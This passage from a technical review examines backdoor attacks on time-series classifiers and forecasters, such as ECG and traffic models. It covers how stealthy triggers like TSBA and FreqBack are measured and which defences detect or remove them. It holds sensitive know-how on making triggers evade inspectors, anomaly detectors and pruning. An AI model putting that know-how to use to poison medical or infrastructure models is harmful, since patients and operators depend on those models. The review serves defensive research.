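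The visual evidence is a few plots. One figure shows the waveform and spectrum of one ECG5000 series and one Earthquakes series, with and without the trigger, and the researchers judge the difference imperceptible. Another compares the triggers of several attacks on a BirdchickEN series, and they describe TSBA's trigger as smooth and more natural than the others. In their review of earlier defences, they state that human inspectors cannot detect the triggered samples, but they report no test with human observers.

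Trigger size and the main attack success rates were also measured on different networks. The RMS figures come from a fully convolutional network, and the success rates come from a TCN, a ResNet and an LSTM. The generator trains together with the classifier, so its triggers may be larger or smaller for another network. The RMS figures apply to an attacker who controls training. The researchers give none for the version in which the attacker only poisons data, although that is where the victim may look through the poisoned samples.

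Tajalli and colleagues show why size and attack success should be measured on the same model. A trigger may leave hardly any trace because the classifier never learned it. One attack they tested, BppAttack, succeeded on only 1% of images from the Imagenette dataset at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and they warn against treating such cases as stealthy.

### Naturalness

Naturalness is how plausible a triggered series is as a real recording of its kind. Distance from the original series is a poor measure of naturalness, as the shifted sine wave shows.

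Powerline noise is a good test case because it imitates real interference in heart recordings, but Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a "suspicious sawtooth effect" along the whole signal. This is partly because the noise is nearly five times as large as TSBA's average trigger, so the comparison does not show which shape would look more natural at equal strength. The example also comes from BirdChicken, whose series are outlines of pictures and could not contain electrical interference.

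A fixed ripple used as a trigger in heartbeat data can differ from real electrical interference. At 250 samples per second, a 150-sample beat lasts 0.6 seconds and contains 36 cycles of 60-hertz hum, while a 200-sample beat lasts 0.8 seconds and contains 48. When software resizes both beats to 140 values, each cycle of real hum spans 3.9 steps in the shorter beat and 2.9 in the longer one, whereas the trigger repeats at the same interval in every beat. A technician who looked at a single beat would probably attribute the ripple to interference from the wiring, but someone who compared many beats could find that the ripple's frequency in real time changes with the patient's heart rate.

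A very small change to a time series can produce values that could not occur in real data. In an electrocardiogram, the voltage in lead II equals the sum of the voltages in leads I and III. A trigger that adds 0.01 millivolts to lead II alone breaks this rule, and a program can detect the mismatch even though no one could see it. Likewise, an appliance that is switched off cannot use −0.01 watts, and a sensor that records in steps of 0.005 cannot return 0.0021.

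Domain constraints are conditions that every real recording of a given kind must meet. Checking a series against them reveals only violations of the conditions someone has written down. Statistical tests may reveal other differences between real and triggered series.

One such test uses autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself moved by a fixed number of steps. For a move of one step, the clean sine wave has an autocorrelation of 0.998. The constant shift leaves it unchanged, the spike lowers it to 0.978, and the alternating change lowers it to 0.959. The lower values are evidence of tampering only if clean recordings of the same kind rarely have values so low, and 0.959 may be ordinary for a noisy sensor.

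A two-sample test makes this comparison between groups. The experimenter computes the difference in a statistic, such as average autocorrelation, between a group of clean series and a group of triggered ones. They then shuffle all the series into two random groups many times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original one. If this happens in only 1% of the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation. The clean group should exclude the originals of the triggered series, because an expert who lacks the originals cannot compare against them either.

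In a discriminator test, the experimenter trains a neural network to tell clean series from triggered ones, instead of choosing a statistic to compare them, and then measures the network's accuracy on new examples of both. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

An effective backdoor limits how well any trigger can do on this test. Suppose a backdoored classifier labels 5% of clean abnormal beats and 95% of triggered ones "normal". Given an equal mix of the two, someone who called every beat labeled "normal" triggered and every other beat clean would be right 95% of the time. The two groups therefore differ in the data, and a separate discriminator that does no better than guessing was too weak or had too few examples. The number of triggered examples a discriminator needs to beat guessing is a more informative result to report, since a defender may have none.

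The attacks on time series make little use of these tests. TSBA has no discriminator, and Jiang and colleagues rely on the cap, the RMS and the plots. *TrojanFlow*, the attack on network traffic, follows domain constraints by only enlarging packets and using whole numbers of bytes. Two attacks on forecasting models use anomaly detectors and penalties on unusual trigger shapes. The most developed human test comes from research on adversarial examples.

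### Whether a series still looks like its class

*TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024), which presents an attack that makes adversarial examples for recurrent networks, proposes a measure of stealthiness that does not depend on the original series. The paper argues that the smallest change is not always the least noticeable, because a series near the edge of its class can look out of place after a tiny change, while one near the centre can absorb a larger change.

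Their measure, the Camouflage Coefficient, compares how far an altered series *x*\* lies from two classes, its true class *i* and the class *j* that the model wrongly gives it:

*C* = (‖*x*\* − *m*ᵢ‖ / *d*ᵢ) / (‖*x*\* − *m*ⱼ‖ / *d*ⱼ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the average of all test series in class *i*, and *d*ᵢ is their average distance from it. Dividing by *d*ᵢ adjusts for some classes being more varied than others. Suppose an altered heartbeat lies 3 units from the average of its true class, whose members typically lie 4 away. It lies 10 units from the average of the wrong class, whose members typically lie 5 away. Then *C* = (3/4) / (10/5) = 0.375. A low value means the series still looks like its true class. A value above 1 means it is closer to the wrong class, relative to how varied each class is, so the model's error is no longer surprising.

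The coefficient can differ between attacks whose changes are the same size. On ECG200, another UCR dataset of heartbeats, TSFool and an older attack called C&W both made changes with a relative size of 4.41%, but the average coefficient was 0.63 for TSFool and 0.95 for C&W. Part of this gap arises because TSFool picks suitable series to alter, whereas the other attacks had to alter all of them. When the researchers gave the other attacks the same selected series, one of them, Boundary Attack, improved its average coefficient over ten datasets from 0.88 to 0.62, which was better than TSFool's 0.81.

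An average also represents a class only roughly. If heartbeats of one class peak at slightly different times, averaging them blurs the peak, and the result may not look like any real heartbeat. A series with a jagged trigger can be close to this average even when the trigger is obvious to an expert.

For backdoors, a low coefficient can help the attacker at test time but expose the attack in the training data. At test time, an attacker who wants an abnormal beat to be classified as normal may want it to keep looking like an ordinary recording of its true class, which gives a low value. In the training data, the same beat is labeled "normal", so a lower value means that it looks less like its label and a cardiologist can more easily see that the label is wrong.

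### The human study

The longer version of the paper, *TSFool* (2022), reports two tests with 65 volunteers aged 18 to 60, using heartbeats from ECG200. In each of the first test's seven questions, volunteers compared an altered heartbeat with other members of its true class and with members of the wrong class, then chose where it fitted better. The true class received 258 votes, or 57%, and the wrong class 164. The true class received the most votes in five of the seven cases, but in one of the other two, 48 of the 65 volunteers preferred the wrong class.

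The second test compared two altered versions of the same heartbeat, one made by TSFool and one by the gradient attack PGD, with the true class. TSFool's version received more votes in all seven comparisons, for a total of 396 out of 455.

The researchers conclude that their coefficient captures what people notice, but the second test does not isolate the coefficient's effect. PGD's changes on ECG200 were also about twice as large as TSFool's (9.22% against 4.41%), so the volunteers may have preferred the smaller change. C&W would have been a better comparison because its changes were the same size as TSFool's and its coefficient was much higher.

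Another limitation is that the volunteers judged fit rather than tampering in both tests. They were never shown an unaltered heartbeat and asked whether someone had changed it, so the study gives no detection rate. The description of the volunteers doesn't mention medical training, and a cardiologist might notice more than they did, or might dismiss something that puzzled them as harmless noise. Even so, the study is stronger evidence about human observers than the hand-picked plots that usually accompany a backdoor attack.

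The paper also supports the idea that people notice changes more easily in a time series than in an image. Wang, Du and colleagues changed one pixel in a photograph and one value in a heartbeat recording, each by 37.7%. The pixel is hard to find, but the heartbeat has an obvious spike. This is only one example, but it suggests that a limit on maximum change taken from image research can be far too loose for time series.

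### Anomaly detectors as observers

Lin and colleagues argue that human judgement is unreliable for time series because reading them often takes specialist knowledge. They therefore tested BackTime, their attack on forecasting models, with two anomaly detectors. GDN learns how the variables in a multivariate series relate to one another, and USAD learns to reconstruct ordinary data. The researchers trained both on clean data and then used them to look for the poisoned parts of the training set.

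The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned part higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | GDN | USAD |
|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 0.545 | 0.515 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 0.527 | 0.518 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 0.533 | 0.498 |
| Weather | 0.645 | 0.539 |
| ETTm1 (electricity) | 0.537 | 0.528 |

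Lin and colleagues describe the results as close to random guessing. That is fair for nine of the ten, but GDN on Weather is clearly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.645. GDN would still produce many false alarms at that level, but it could help a defender decide which parts of a dataset to examine first.

The experiment lacks a positive control, a trigger that any competent detector should find. The paper compares BackTime with cruder triggers, such as random noise, on attack success but not on detection. If GDN and USAD also missed the cruder triggers, the low detection scores would reflect weak detectors more than a well-hidden attack.

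*TSFool* compares how well four detectors find the alterations made by four attacks on the ten UCR datasets. An LSTM-based detector found 71% of PGD's alterations and 32% of TSFool's, so TSFool is harder to detect. Only 21% of the detector's alarms were correct for PGD and 7% for TSFool, so a hospital that investigated every alarm would spend most of its time on unaltered heartbeats.

Results for forecasting models do not carry over directly to classifiers. In a forecasting attack, the poisoned data contain a trigger and the target pattern that the attacker wants the model to predict, and a detector can respond to either. According to *Beyond Immediate Activation*, BackTime is less stealthy than it could be because the target pattern has to follow the trigger immediately and in the same position in every affected variable, whereas real variables often respond with different delays. A poisoned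 classification sample contains a trigger and a changed label but no target pattern, so an anomaly detector that ignores labels can respond only to the trigger.

Whether simultaneous changes across channels are natural depends on the source. Mains interference reaches all the leads of a heart monitor at the same time, so a ripple in only one lead would be odd. In a traffic network, congestion takes time to spread, so a jam that appeared at the same moment on roads many kilometres apart would be odd.

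### Smoothness and range as part of the attack

Some attackers build a measure of naturalness into the search for a trigger. *BadTime*, a forecasting attack, adds two penalties to the loss that it minimises. For each pair of neighbouring trigger values *τ*ᵢ₋₁ and *τ*ᵢ, the smoothness penalty is

max(|*τ*ᵢ − *τ*ᵢ₋₁| − 0.8, 0)²

so steps of up to 0.8 cost nothing and larger ones cost increasingly more. The range penalty is the amount by which a trigger value lies above the highest or below the lowest value of that variable in the data. The full loss averages both penalties over the trigger.

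These rules would catch different changes in the three altered sine waves. The spike violates the smoothness rule by creating steps of 0.94 and 1.06, but it stays within the wave's range because it reaches only 1.0. The constant shift is smooth but raises the top of the wave to 1.1, which is out of range. The alternating change also goes slightly out of range at the top and bottom, but its jagged shape does not violate the smoothness rule because its largest step is only 0.26.

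The smoothness rule compares the first trigger value with the value just before it, averaged over a batch of training samples. It has no term for the jump from the last trigger value back to the original signal, so a trigger could end abruptly without penalty. Because the comparison at the start uses an average, a trigger could also begin with a visible jump in an individual series.

Lin and colleagues, by contrast, treat rapid fluctuations as natural because real data contain them. Their penalty therefore favours triggers whose values add up to zero. The alternating change meets this condition exactly, while the constant shift, whose values add up to 10, scores badly. A trigger that rises for two steps and falls for two also adds up to zero, so the penalty does not guarantee rapid fluctuation.

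Neither rule is right for every kind of signal. A smooth trigger can stand out in data from a noisy traffic sensor, just as a jagged one stands out in a filtered heartbeat recording. Clean data can show whether a rule suits a particular dataset. For example, if 99% of the steps between consecutive values are smaller than 0.3, a threshold of 0.8 is too loose.

A penalty also doesn't guarantee a stealthy trigger, because attack success can outweigh it. In *BadTime*, the default weights are 0.01 for smoothness and 15 for the trigger's success, so researchers still have to measure how smooth the finished triggers are.

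### What a sound report of stealthiness would contain

Tajalli and colleagues recommend that a paper state the threat model, the poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success alongside any evidence of stealthiness, and name the kind of trace that it measured. For time series classifiers, a sound report would include the following:

- **The observer.** The report says who is supposed to miss the trigger, at which stage, and whether they have the original series.
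- **Size and shape.** It gives maximum change, RMS and a measure of smoothness, with their units, before and after any normalisation. It includes the worst cases as well as the average, and uses the same model for these figures and the attack success rate.
- **Training and test triggers.** It measures both. In the image study, Narcissus triggers had a Euclidean distance of 3.43 in the CIFAR-10 training data and 9.98 at test time. Attacks on time series that compute new triggers against the finished model could have a similar gap.
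- **Naturalness.** It compares triggered series with other clean series of the same kind, and checks physical rules such as the relationship between ECG leads.
- **Detectors.** It gives the rate of false alarms, and shows that the same detector can find an obvious trigger such as a single spike.
- **Experts.** Specialists see a mixture of clean and triggered series without knowing which is which. If they call 30 of 100 triggered heartbeats suspicious, the trigger is well hidden if they also suspect 28 of 100 clean ones, and poorly hidden if they suspect only 2.
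- **Labels.** If the attack relabels training data, specialists also see the poisoned samples with their new labels, and the report says how many they reject compared with clean samples.

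## Whether defences find or remove the trigger

A trigger that people and anomaly detectors miss in the signal may still leave traces in the trained classifier or in how it learns. The threat model determines which traces a victim can look for. Someone who downloads a finished model can inspect or repair it, while someone who trains a model on outside data can also change the training.

### Three defences for a finished model

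Neural Cleanse, published in 2019 for image classifiers, searches for a small pattern that sends inputs of every kind to one class. For each class *t*, the defender takes clean series and looks for a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, with a value between 0 and 1 at every time step, that minimise

average of ℓ(*f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*), *t*) + *λ* Σ *m*ᵢ

The first term is small when the pattern produces class *t*, and the second is small when the mask covers few time steps. Making the classifier assign every heartbeat to one class normally takes a large change. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, a planted trigger is a likely reason.

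To decide whether a mask is much smaller than the others, the defender calculates an anomaly index for each class. The index is the distance between that class's mask size and the median mask size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances across all classes. Defenders usually treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. They can then add the reconstructed trigger to clean series and retrain the classifier on these series with their correct labels, which is called unlearning.

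The method needs a single small pattern that works on all inputs, so Nguyen and Tran gave each image its own trigger. A fixed ripple along the whole series is also a problem for the method, because the mask would have to cover every time step.

Fine-pruning combines pruning and retraining, the two defences that Wang and colleagues designed their ECG attack to withstand. It relies on the network detecting the trigger with neurons it hardly uses for ordinary signals. It doesn't require the trigger to have a particular shape, but it may fail if the backdoor uses the same neurons as normal classification.

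Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for fragile neurons instead of idle ones. In a backdoored network, small changes to the weights of certain neurons can make the network classify clean inputs as the target class. The defender gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, then searches for values that keep the loss on clean data low even under the most damaging small weight changes. The defender then removes the neurons whose mask values end up near zero.

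### TSBA under the three defences in 2022

Jiang and colleagues applied all three defences to a fully convolutional network on each of their 13 datasets. They removed 30% of the neurons in fine-pruning and allowed weight changes of up to 40% in ANP. The table gives the range of losses in attack success, in percentage points:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed block | 42.1–58.9 | 38.3–55.2 | 43.7–58.4 |
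| Covered peaks | 45.1–62.0 | 41.2–53.4 | 46.4–61.6 |
| Powerline noise | 25.2–41.6 | 58.8–73.5 | 62.3–77.4 |
| TSBA, attacker controls training | 0.2–3.0 | 1.8–4.3 | 4.9–9.0 |
| TSBA, attacker only poisons data | 1.4–5.4 | 2.9–7.9 | 6.4–9.1 |

The two short patterns had succeeded only about half the time to begin with, so these losses left them with almost no successes. TSBA lost less than 10 points in every test.

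Neural Cleanse had little effect on TSBA, whose triggers cover the whole series. Some of this resistance may come from the triggers' length rather than from how they differ between samples. Powerline noise also covers the whole series, and Neural Cleanse reduced its success by only about half, even though the noise is a fixed pattern.

Two of the paper's summary statements do not fit its results. It reports that the success rates of all three simple triggers fell below 10% under the defences, but powerline noise started at 64% to 81%, so Neural Cleanse must have left its rate well above 10%. The paper also states that TSBA's success rate stayed above 80%, but the version that only poisons data averaged 81.6% before any defence and started below 80% on several datasets. The exact final rates are uncertain because the paper measures the drops in success against its main results, which do not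 include the fully convolutional network.

### Much larger losses after fine-pruning in 2025

Huang and colleagues obtained very different results. They removed 30% of the neurons from each of their five classifiers and retrained the classifiers on the training set for ten epochs. For the recurrent and attention-based networks, they removed individual weights instead of neurons. The table shows attack success with a single target, averaged over the classifiers:

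| Dataset | TSBA, no defence | TSBA, after pruning | TSBA, after retraining | FreqBack, no defence | FreqBack, after pruning | FreqBack, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 99.5% | 76.6% | 61.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 92.3% |
| Climate | 100.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| Stock | 89.6% | 73.5% | 65.2% | 100.0% | 66.1% | 84.8% |
| Epilepsy | 92.9% | 78.6% | 37.6% | 99.5% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
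| RacketSports | 95.1% | 78.7% | 54.2% | 99.6% | 80.0% | 91.6% |
| UWave | 99.0% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 97.1% | 65.1% | 59.0% |
| Eye | 90.3% | 65.2% | 36.8% | 98.7% | 88.4% | 94.8% |
| Average | 95.2% | 73.1% | 53.0% | 99.2% | 76.4% | 79.9% |

TSBA lost 42 points on average, roughly half through pruning and half through retraining. In 2022, its largest loss to fine-pruning was 7.9 points.

The poisoning rate is an obvious difference, since Huang and colleagues used 50% and the 2022 study used 10%. But a third set of results makes it an unlikely main cause. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, also tested fine-pruning against TSBA at a poisoning rate of 10%. The first three researchers are the same as in the 2022 study, yet the losses were as large as those in 2025:

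| Study | Classifier | Poisoning rate | Loss of attack success | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 2022 | Fully convolutional network | 10% | 1.8–7.9 points | 0.5–4.6 points |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-34 | 10% | 34.5–40.0 points | 16.0–34.6 points |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Average of five classifiers | 50% | 24.4–55.3 points | up to 18.1 points |

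The last column suggests a better explanation, which is that pruning did far more damage in the two later studies. In the 2024 study, the researchers removed neurons from the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy fell below a set limit. In the 2025 study, pruning alone cut the average clean accuracy of the TSBA classifiers from 76.3% to 51.0%, and retraining restored it only to 66.4%. The network used in 2022 could apparently lose 30% of its neurons with little effect on how it classified ordinary signals, probably because many of its neurons were idle.

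The results are compatible if TSBA's triggers mix deeply with the clean signal inside the network, as Jiang and colleagues argued in 2022. In that case, removing idle neurons leaves the backdoor intact, while removing more neurons weakens both the backdoor and normal classification. Fine-pruning can then reduce TSBA's success, but only by lowering accuracy more than many users would accept. Pruning the same classifier by different amounts at both poisoning rates would test this explanation directly.

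FreqBack's results are harder to interpret. After pruning, retraining on clean data raised its success rate again on five of the seven datasets. Clean data cannot teach a network to respond to a trigger, so retraining must have restored something that ordinary classification also needs. One would expect this if many FreqBack triggers are only adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues do not say whether they computed new triggers against the repaired classifiers. If they did, the 79.9% figure needs the same clean-model control as FreqBack's original success rates.

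They also tried Feature Shift Tuning, which resets the network's final layer and retrains the whole network on a small amount of clean data. They report that FreqBack resisted this as well, but they gave the defence only 2% of the clean data. On Epilepsy, a dataset with four classes, that is about four series.

### Missed and false detections by Neural Cleanse

Huang and colleagues found triggers in time series hard to reconstruct, so they made Neural Cleanse more sensitive. They accepted reconstructed triggers that worked on 90% of series and lowered the threshold for the anomaly index to 0.8.

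That threshold is very low for a dataset with four classes, such as Epilepsy or RacketSports. Suppose the four masks have sizes 6, 10, 14 and 18, which are evenly spaced and contain no outlier. The median is 12, the distances from it are 6, 2, 2 and 6, and their median is 4. The smallest mask has an index of 6 / (1.4826 × 4), or about 1.0, so the defender would report a backdoor. With four classes, the index of the smallest mask cannot be lower than 0.67. If the sizes were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, that index would exceed 0.8 about 83% of the time.

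Despite this, most searches found nothing. The researchers used three datasets and five classifiers, which gives 15 backdoored models for each attack:

| Attack and defence | Correct target | Wrong target | No target found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA, standard Neural Cleanse | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| FreqBack, standard Neural Cleanse | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| FreqBack, frequency-guided Neural Cleanse | 10 | 2 | 3 |

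Since the anomaly index is so easy to exceed, the misses on the four-class datasets probably occurred because the search found no pattern that worked on 90% of series. This is plausible for FreqBack, which computes a new trigger for each series.

Finding the right target did not always help. With the BiRNN on Epilepsy, unlearning left TSBA's success rate at 100%. With the TCN, unlearning reduced the rate from 92.9% to 0%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 56.4%.

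The frequency-guided version assumes that the defender knows how FreqBack works. It adds a term to the search that favours patterns whose frequencies resemble the classifier's heatmap. This raised the number of correct targets from 3 to 10, including those for all five classifiers on UWave, where a guess would be right one time in eight.

Unlearning then failed for half of the ten classifiers with correctly identified targets, since FreqBack still succeeded on more than 90% of series. In four others its success fell below 50%:

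| Dataset and classifier | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RacketSports, LSTM | 100.0% | 42.2% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
| UWave, LSTM | 91.6% | 41.0% | 62.5% | 54.6% |
| UWave, DynamicConv | 94.0% | 33.7% | 77.3% | 61.4% |
| UWave, TCN | 100.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 31.8% |

The reconstructed pattern seems similar enough to the real triggers to reveal the target class, but too different for unlearning to reliably remove the backdoor.

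Huang and colleagues do not report how either version performs on classifiers without a backdoor. Such a low threshold could cause many false alarms, so a hospital could not conclude much from an alarm about a model it had downloaded.

### End-to-end anti-backdoor learning

Victims who train their own classifier can try to keep it from learning the backdoor. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a 2021 method for images, uses the fact that networks often learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the many shapes of an abnormal heartbeat. ABL trains the network normally, isolates the samples with the lowest loss, and then trains the network to unlearn them.

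Jiang and colleagues turned this into a single training process in 2024 and called it E2ABL. They added a second output branch, or head, to the early layers of a ResNet-34. It acts as a small network that can learn simple rules, such as the link between a trigger and a label, but struggles with the full task. Training works as follows:

1. The second head trains on all the data for two epochs.
2. The defender ranks the samples by how fast their loss falls. The 20% with the steepest drop become suspects.
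3. The main head trains on the other 80%, and the second head trains on the suspects with their given labels.
4. For the most suspicious 1% of all samples, the defender takes the second head's most common prediction as the likely target class. The main head then assigns each of these samples its most probable other label and trains on the corrected samples.
5. The defender updates the groups after every epoch and discards the second head at the end.

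The ranking scores each sample by dividing its changes in loss from one epoch to the next by 1, 4, 9 and so on, then adding the results, so early changes count most. If a sample's loss goes from 1.6 to 0.2 to 0.1, its score is −1.4 − 0.1/4 = −1.425. A sample whose loss goes from 1.6 to 1.2 to 0.8 scores −0.4 − 0.4/4 = −0.5 and looks much less suspicious.

The researchers tested E2ABL on three multivariate datasets with 10% of the training data poisoned. They used TSBA in the version that only poisons data, TimeTrojan-DE, and a version of TimeTrojan based on the gradient method FGSM. They compared E2ABL with fine-pruning, ABL and neural attention distillation (NAD), which retrains the network on a small clean dataset under the guidance of a second network. The averages over the three datasets are:

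| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Fine-pruning | NAD | ABL | E2ABL | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeTrojan-FGSM | 82.2% | 18.5% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 80.5% | 90.8% |
| TimeTrojan-DE | 97.0% | 33.5% | 18.8% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 77.9% | 90.0% |
| TSBA | 96.8% | 58.9% | 50.4% | 16.8% | 13.4% | 90.4% | 88.5% |

Clean accuracy averaged 92.8% without an attack, so E2ABL recovered most of the accuracy lost to TimeTrojan, without using any clean data. These are the best published results for a defence against TSBA. ABL, the older method of isolating samples that the network learns quickly, was within 4 points of E2ABL on all three attacks, so most of the protection comes from that isolation.

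The paper's dataset names appear to be wrong. It lists ECG5000 as multivariate, although that dataset has one channel, and the 99.6% clean accuracy it gives for ECG5000 matches ArabicDigits in the 2022 study. The accuracy it gives for ArabicDigits matches another heartbeat dataset. Without a defence, TSBA's success rate on UWave is 94.1%, compared with 69.4% to 76.7% in 2022, and the paper does not explain the increase.

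E2ABL also assumes that less than 20% of the data is poisoned. If 50 of the 500 series in an ECG5000 training set were poisoned, all 50 would have to be among the 100 suspects to keep the main head's data clean. On an image dataset, attack success rose noticeably even when fewer than five poisoned samples were missed. The researchers did not test an attacker who makes the trigger slower to learn.

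### Isolating the series that activate the last layers

Dong and colleagues proposed a defence against their own attack, TrojanTime, which adds a fixed trigger to a finished classifier. They noticed that triggered series produced unusually strong activity in the classifier's last layers. The defender therefore ranks the available series by this activity and treats the top 5% as poisoned and the rest as clean. For 20 epochs, the classifier then trains to minimise

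loss on the clean group − *α* × loss on the poisoned group

The minus sign makes the classifier less likely to give the suspected series their poisoned label. The weight *α* falls from 10 to 1, so unlearning dominates at first.

The researchers tested two classifiers with three types of trigger on four datasets. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
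|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 74.9% | 15.1% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| TwoPatterns | 48.6% | 2.5% | 86.1% | 93.6% |
| Coffee | 76.9% | 29.5% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| BirdChicken | 93.3% | 53.3% | 70.8% | 70.0% |

The defence worked well on the two larger datasets. Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to training sets of about 20 series, where the top 5% is a single series.

On Coffee, some of the apparent successes came with a collapse in clean accuracy. With the fixed and random patterns, LSTMFCN ended with an attack success rate of 0% but a clean accuracy of 46.4%. That accuracy equals the share of test series outside the target class, so the classifier had almost certainly stopped predicting that class. A large *α* encourages this, because never predicting the target class is an easy way to raise the loss on the poisoned group.

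It is also unclear where a real defender would get the triggered series. The experiments used data in which 10% of the series were poisoned. But in TrojanTime's threat model the attacker never touches the victim's data, so the victim's training set contains no triggers. The defender would have to collect inputs sent to the classifier in use and hope that some were part of an attack. Dong and colleagues did not test the defence on TSBA or FreqBack.

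### New defences for forecasting models

Two papers from 2026 study defences for forecasting models, where the attacker plants both a trigger and the false values that should follow it. In May, *TimeGuard* adapted 13 defences from classification and measured the error between the forecast and the attacker's target, so a higher error means a weaker attack. On traffic data poisoned by the BackTime attack, the error was 14.2 without a defence. Fine-pruning raised it to 19.7 and ABL only to 14.5.

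The researchers identify two reasons the defences fail. Attackers usually poison only some channels of a multivariate series, which dilutes the signal for defences that judge a whole sample. Poisoned samples also reach the same loss as clean ones within a few epochs, which removes the difference that ABL depends on. The researchers suspect this happens because the model predicts continuous values and its training windows overlap. Neither is true of a classifier of separate heartbeats, so ABL's failure here does not contradict the E2ABL results.

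TimeGuard, the defence proposed in the paper of the same name, decides separately for each channel which stretches of data to trust. It starts training on stretches that pass two tests, then gradually adds others. The first test selects stretches that differ from their nearest neighbours, because poisoned stretches tend to be unusually alike. The second trains a model to predict the past from the future, because an attacker links the trigger to the target in only one direction. The error rose to 39.3 under BackTime and from 14.7 to 57.8 under a forecasting version of FreqBack, while clean accuracy changed by less than 3%.

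Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, propose testing the training targets instead of looking for the trigger. They prove that when a model minimises squared error, a trigger shifts its forecast by exactly the average difference between the poisoned targets and the natural continuation. An attacker can vary individual targets, but they must keep a shared difference or the model does not learn the shift. In two published attacks, the planted targets had a correlation of 1.000 with one another, while clean stretches from the same time of day had correlations close to 0 on traffic and weather data.

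Obioma and colleagues' defence, SafeTime, searches each channel for movements that recur more often than the daily cycle explains. It then replaces all the training targets of a suspicious channel with values predicted from the other channels. They measure the "implanted effect", which is attack success with the trigger minus attack success without it. SafeTime reduced BackTime's average implanted effect from 0.644 to 0.013. It found 351 of 352 poisoned channels even when the attacker could run the whole defence in advance and choose the poison accordingly. False alarms were common in one weather dataset, where it flagged 9 of the 15 untouched channels.

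### What could carry over to classification

The implanted effect is the simplest idea to transfer, since it subtracts the errors that a damaged classifier makes without the trigger. After fine-pruning, the TSBA classifiers on Epilepsy were only 64.7% accurate on clean data, so the trigger may not be the cause of part of the remaining 37.6% attack success.

TimeGuard's separate treatment of channels is less promising. In classification, each series has one label for all its channels, so the defender cannot trust the label for one channel and reject it for another. TSBA can also alter every channel, and some series, such as an ECG5000 heartbeat, have only one channel. Predicting the past from the future has no direct equivalent in classification, because a label contains far too little information to reconstruct a series.

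A defender could in principle test the targets, but a classifier's targets are labels, which have no shape that could recur. That leaves checking for a mismatch between label and series, like the one a cardiologist could spot in the earlier ECG5000 example. A defender could automate this check by looking for series whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours. TSBA's triggers are so small that an abnormal beat containing one should still be closest to other abnormal beats. A neural network trained on the poisoned data would be less reliable for this check, because it might have learned the trigger and predict the false label.

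This search would also find ordinary labelling mistakes, but those should be spread over several classes, whereas an attack with a single target moves all its poisoned samples into one. Both the search and a cardiologist's review of the labels would miss clean-label attacks, and neither would help a victim who downloads a finished model.
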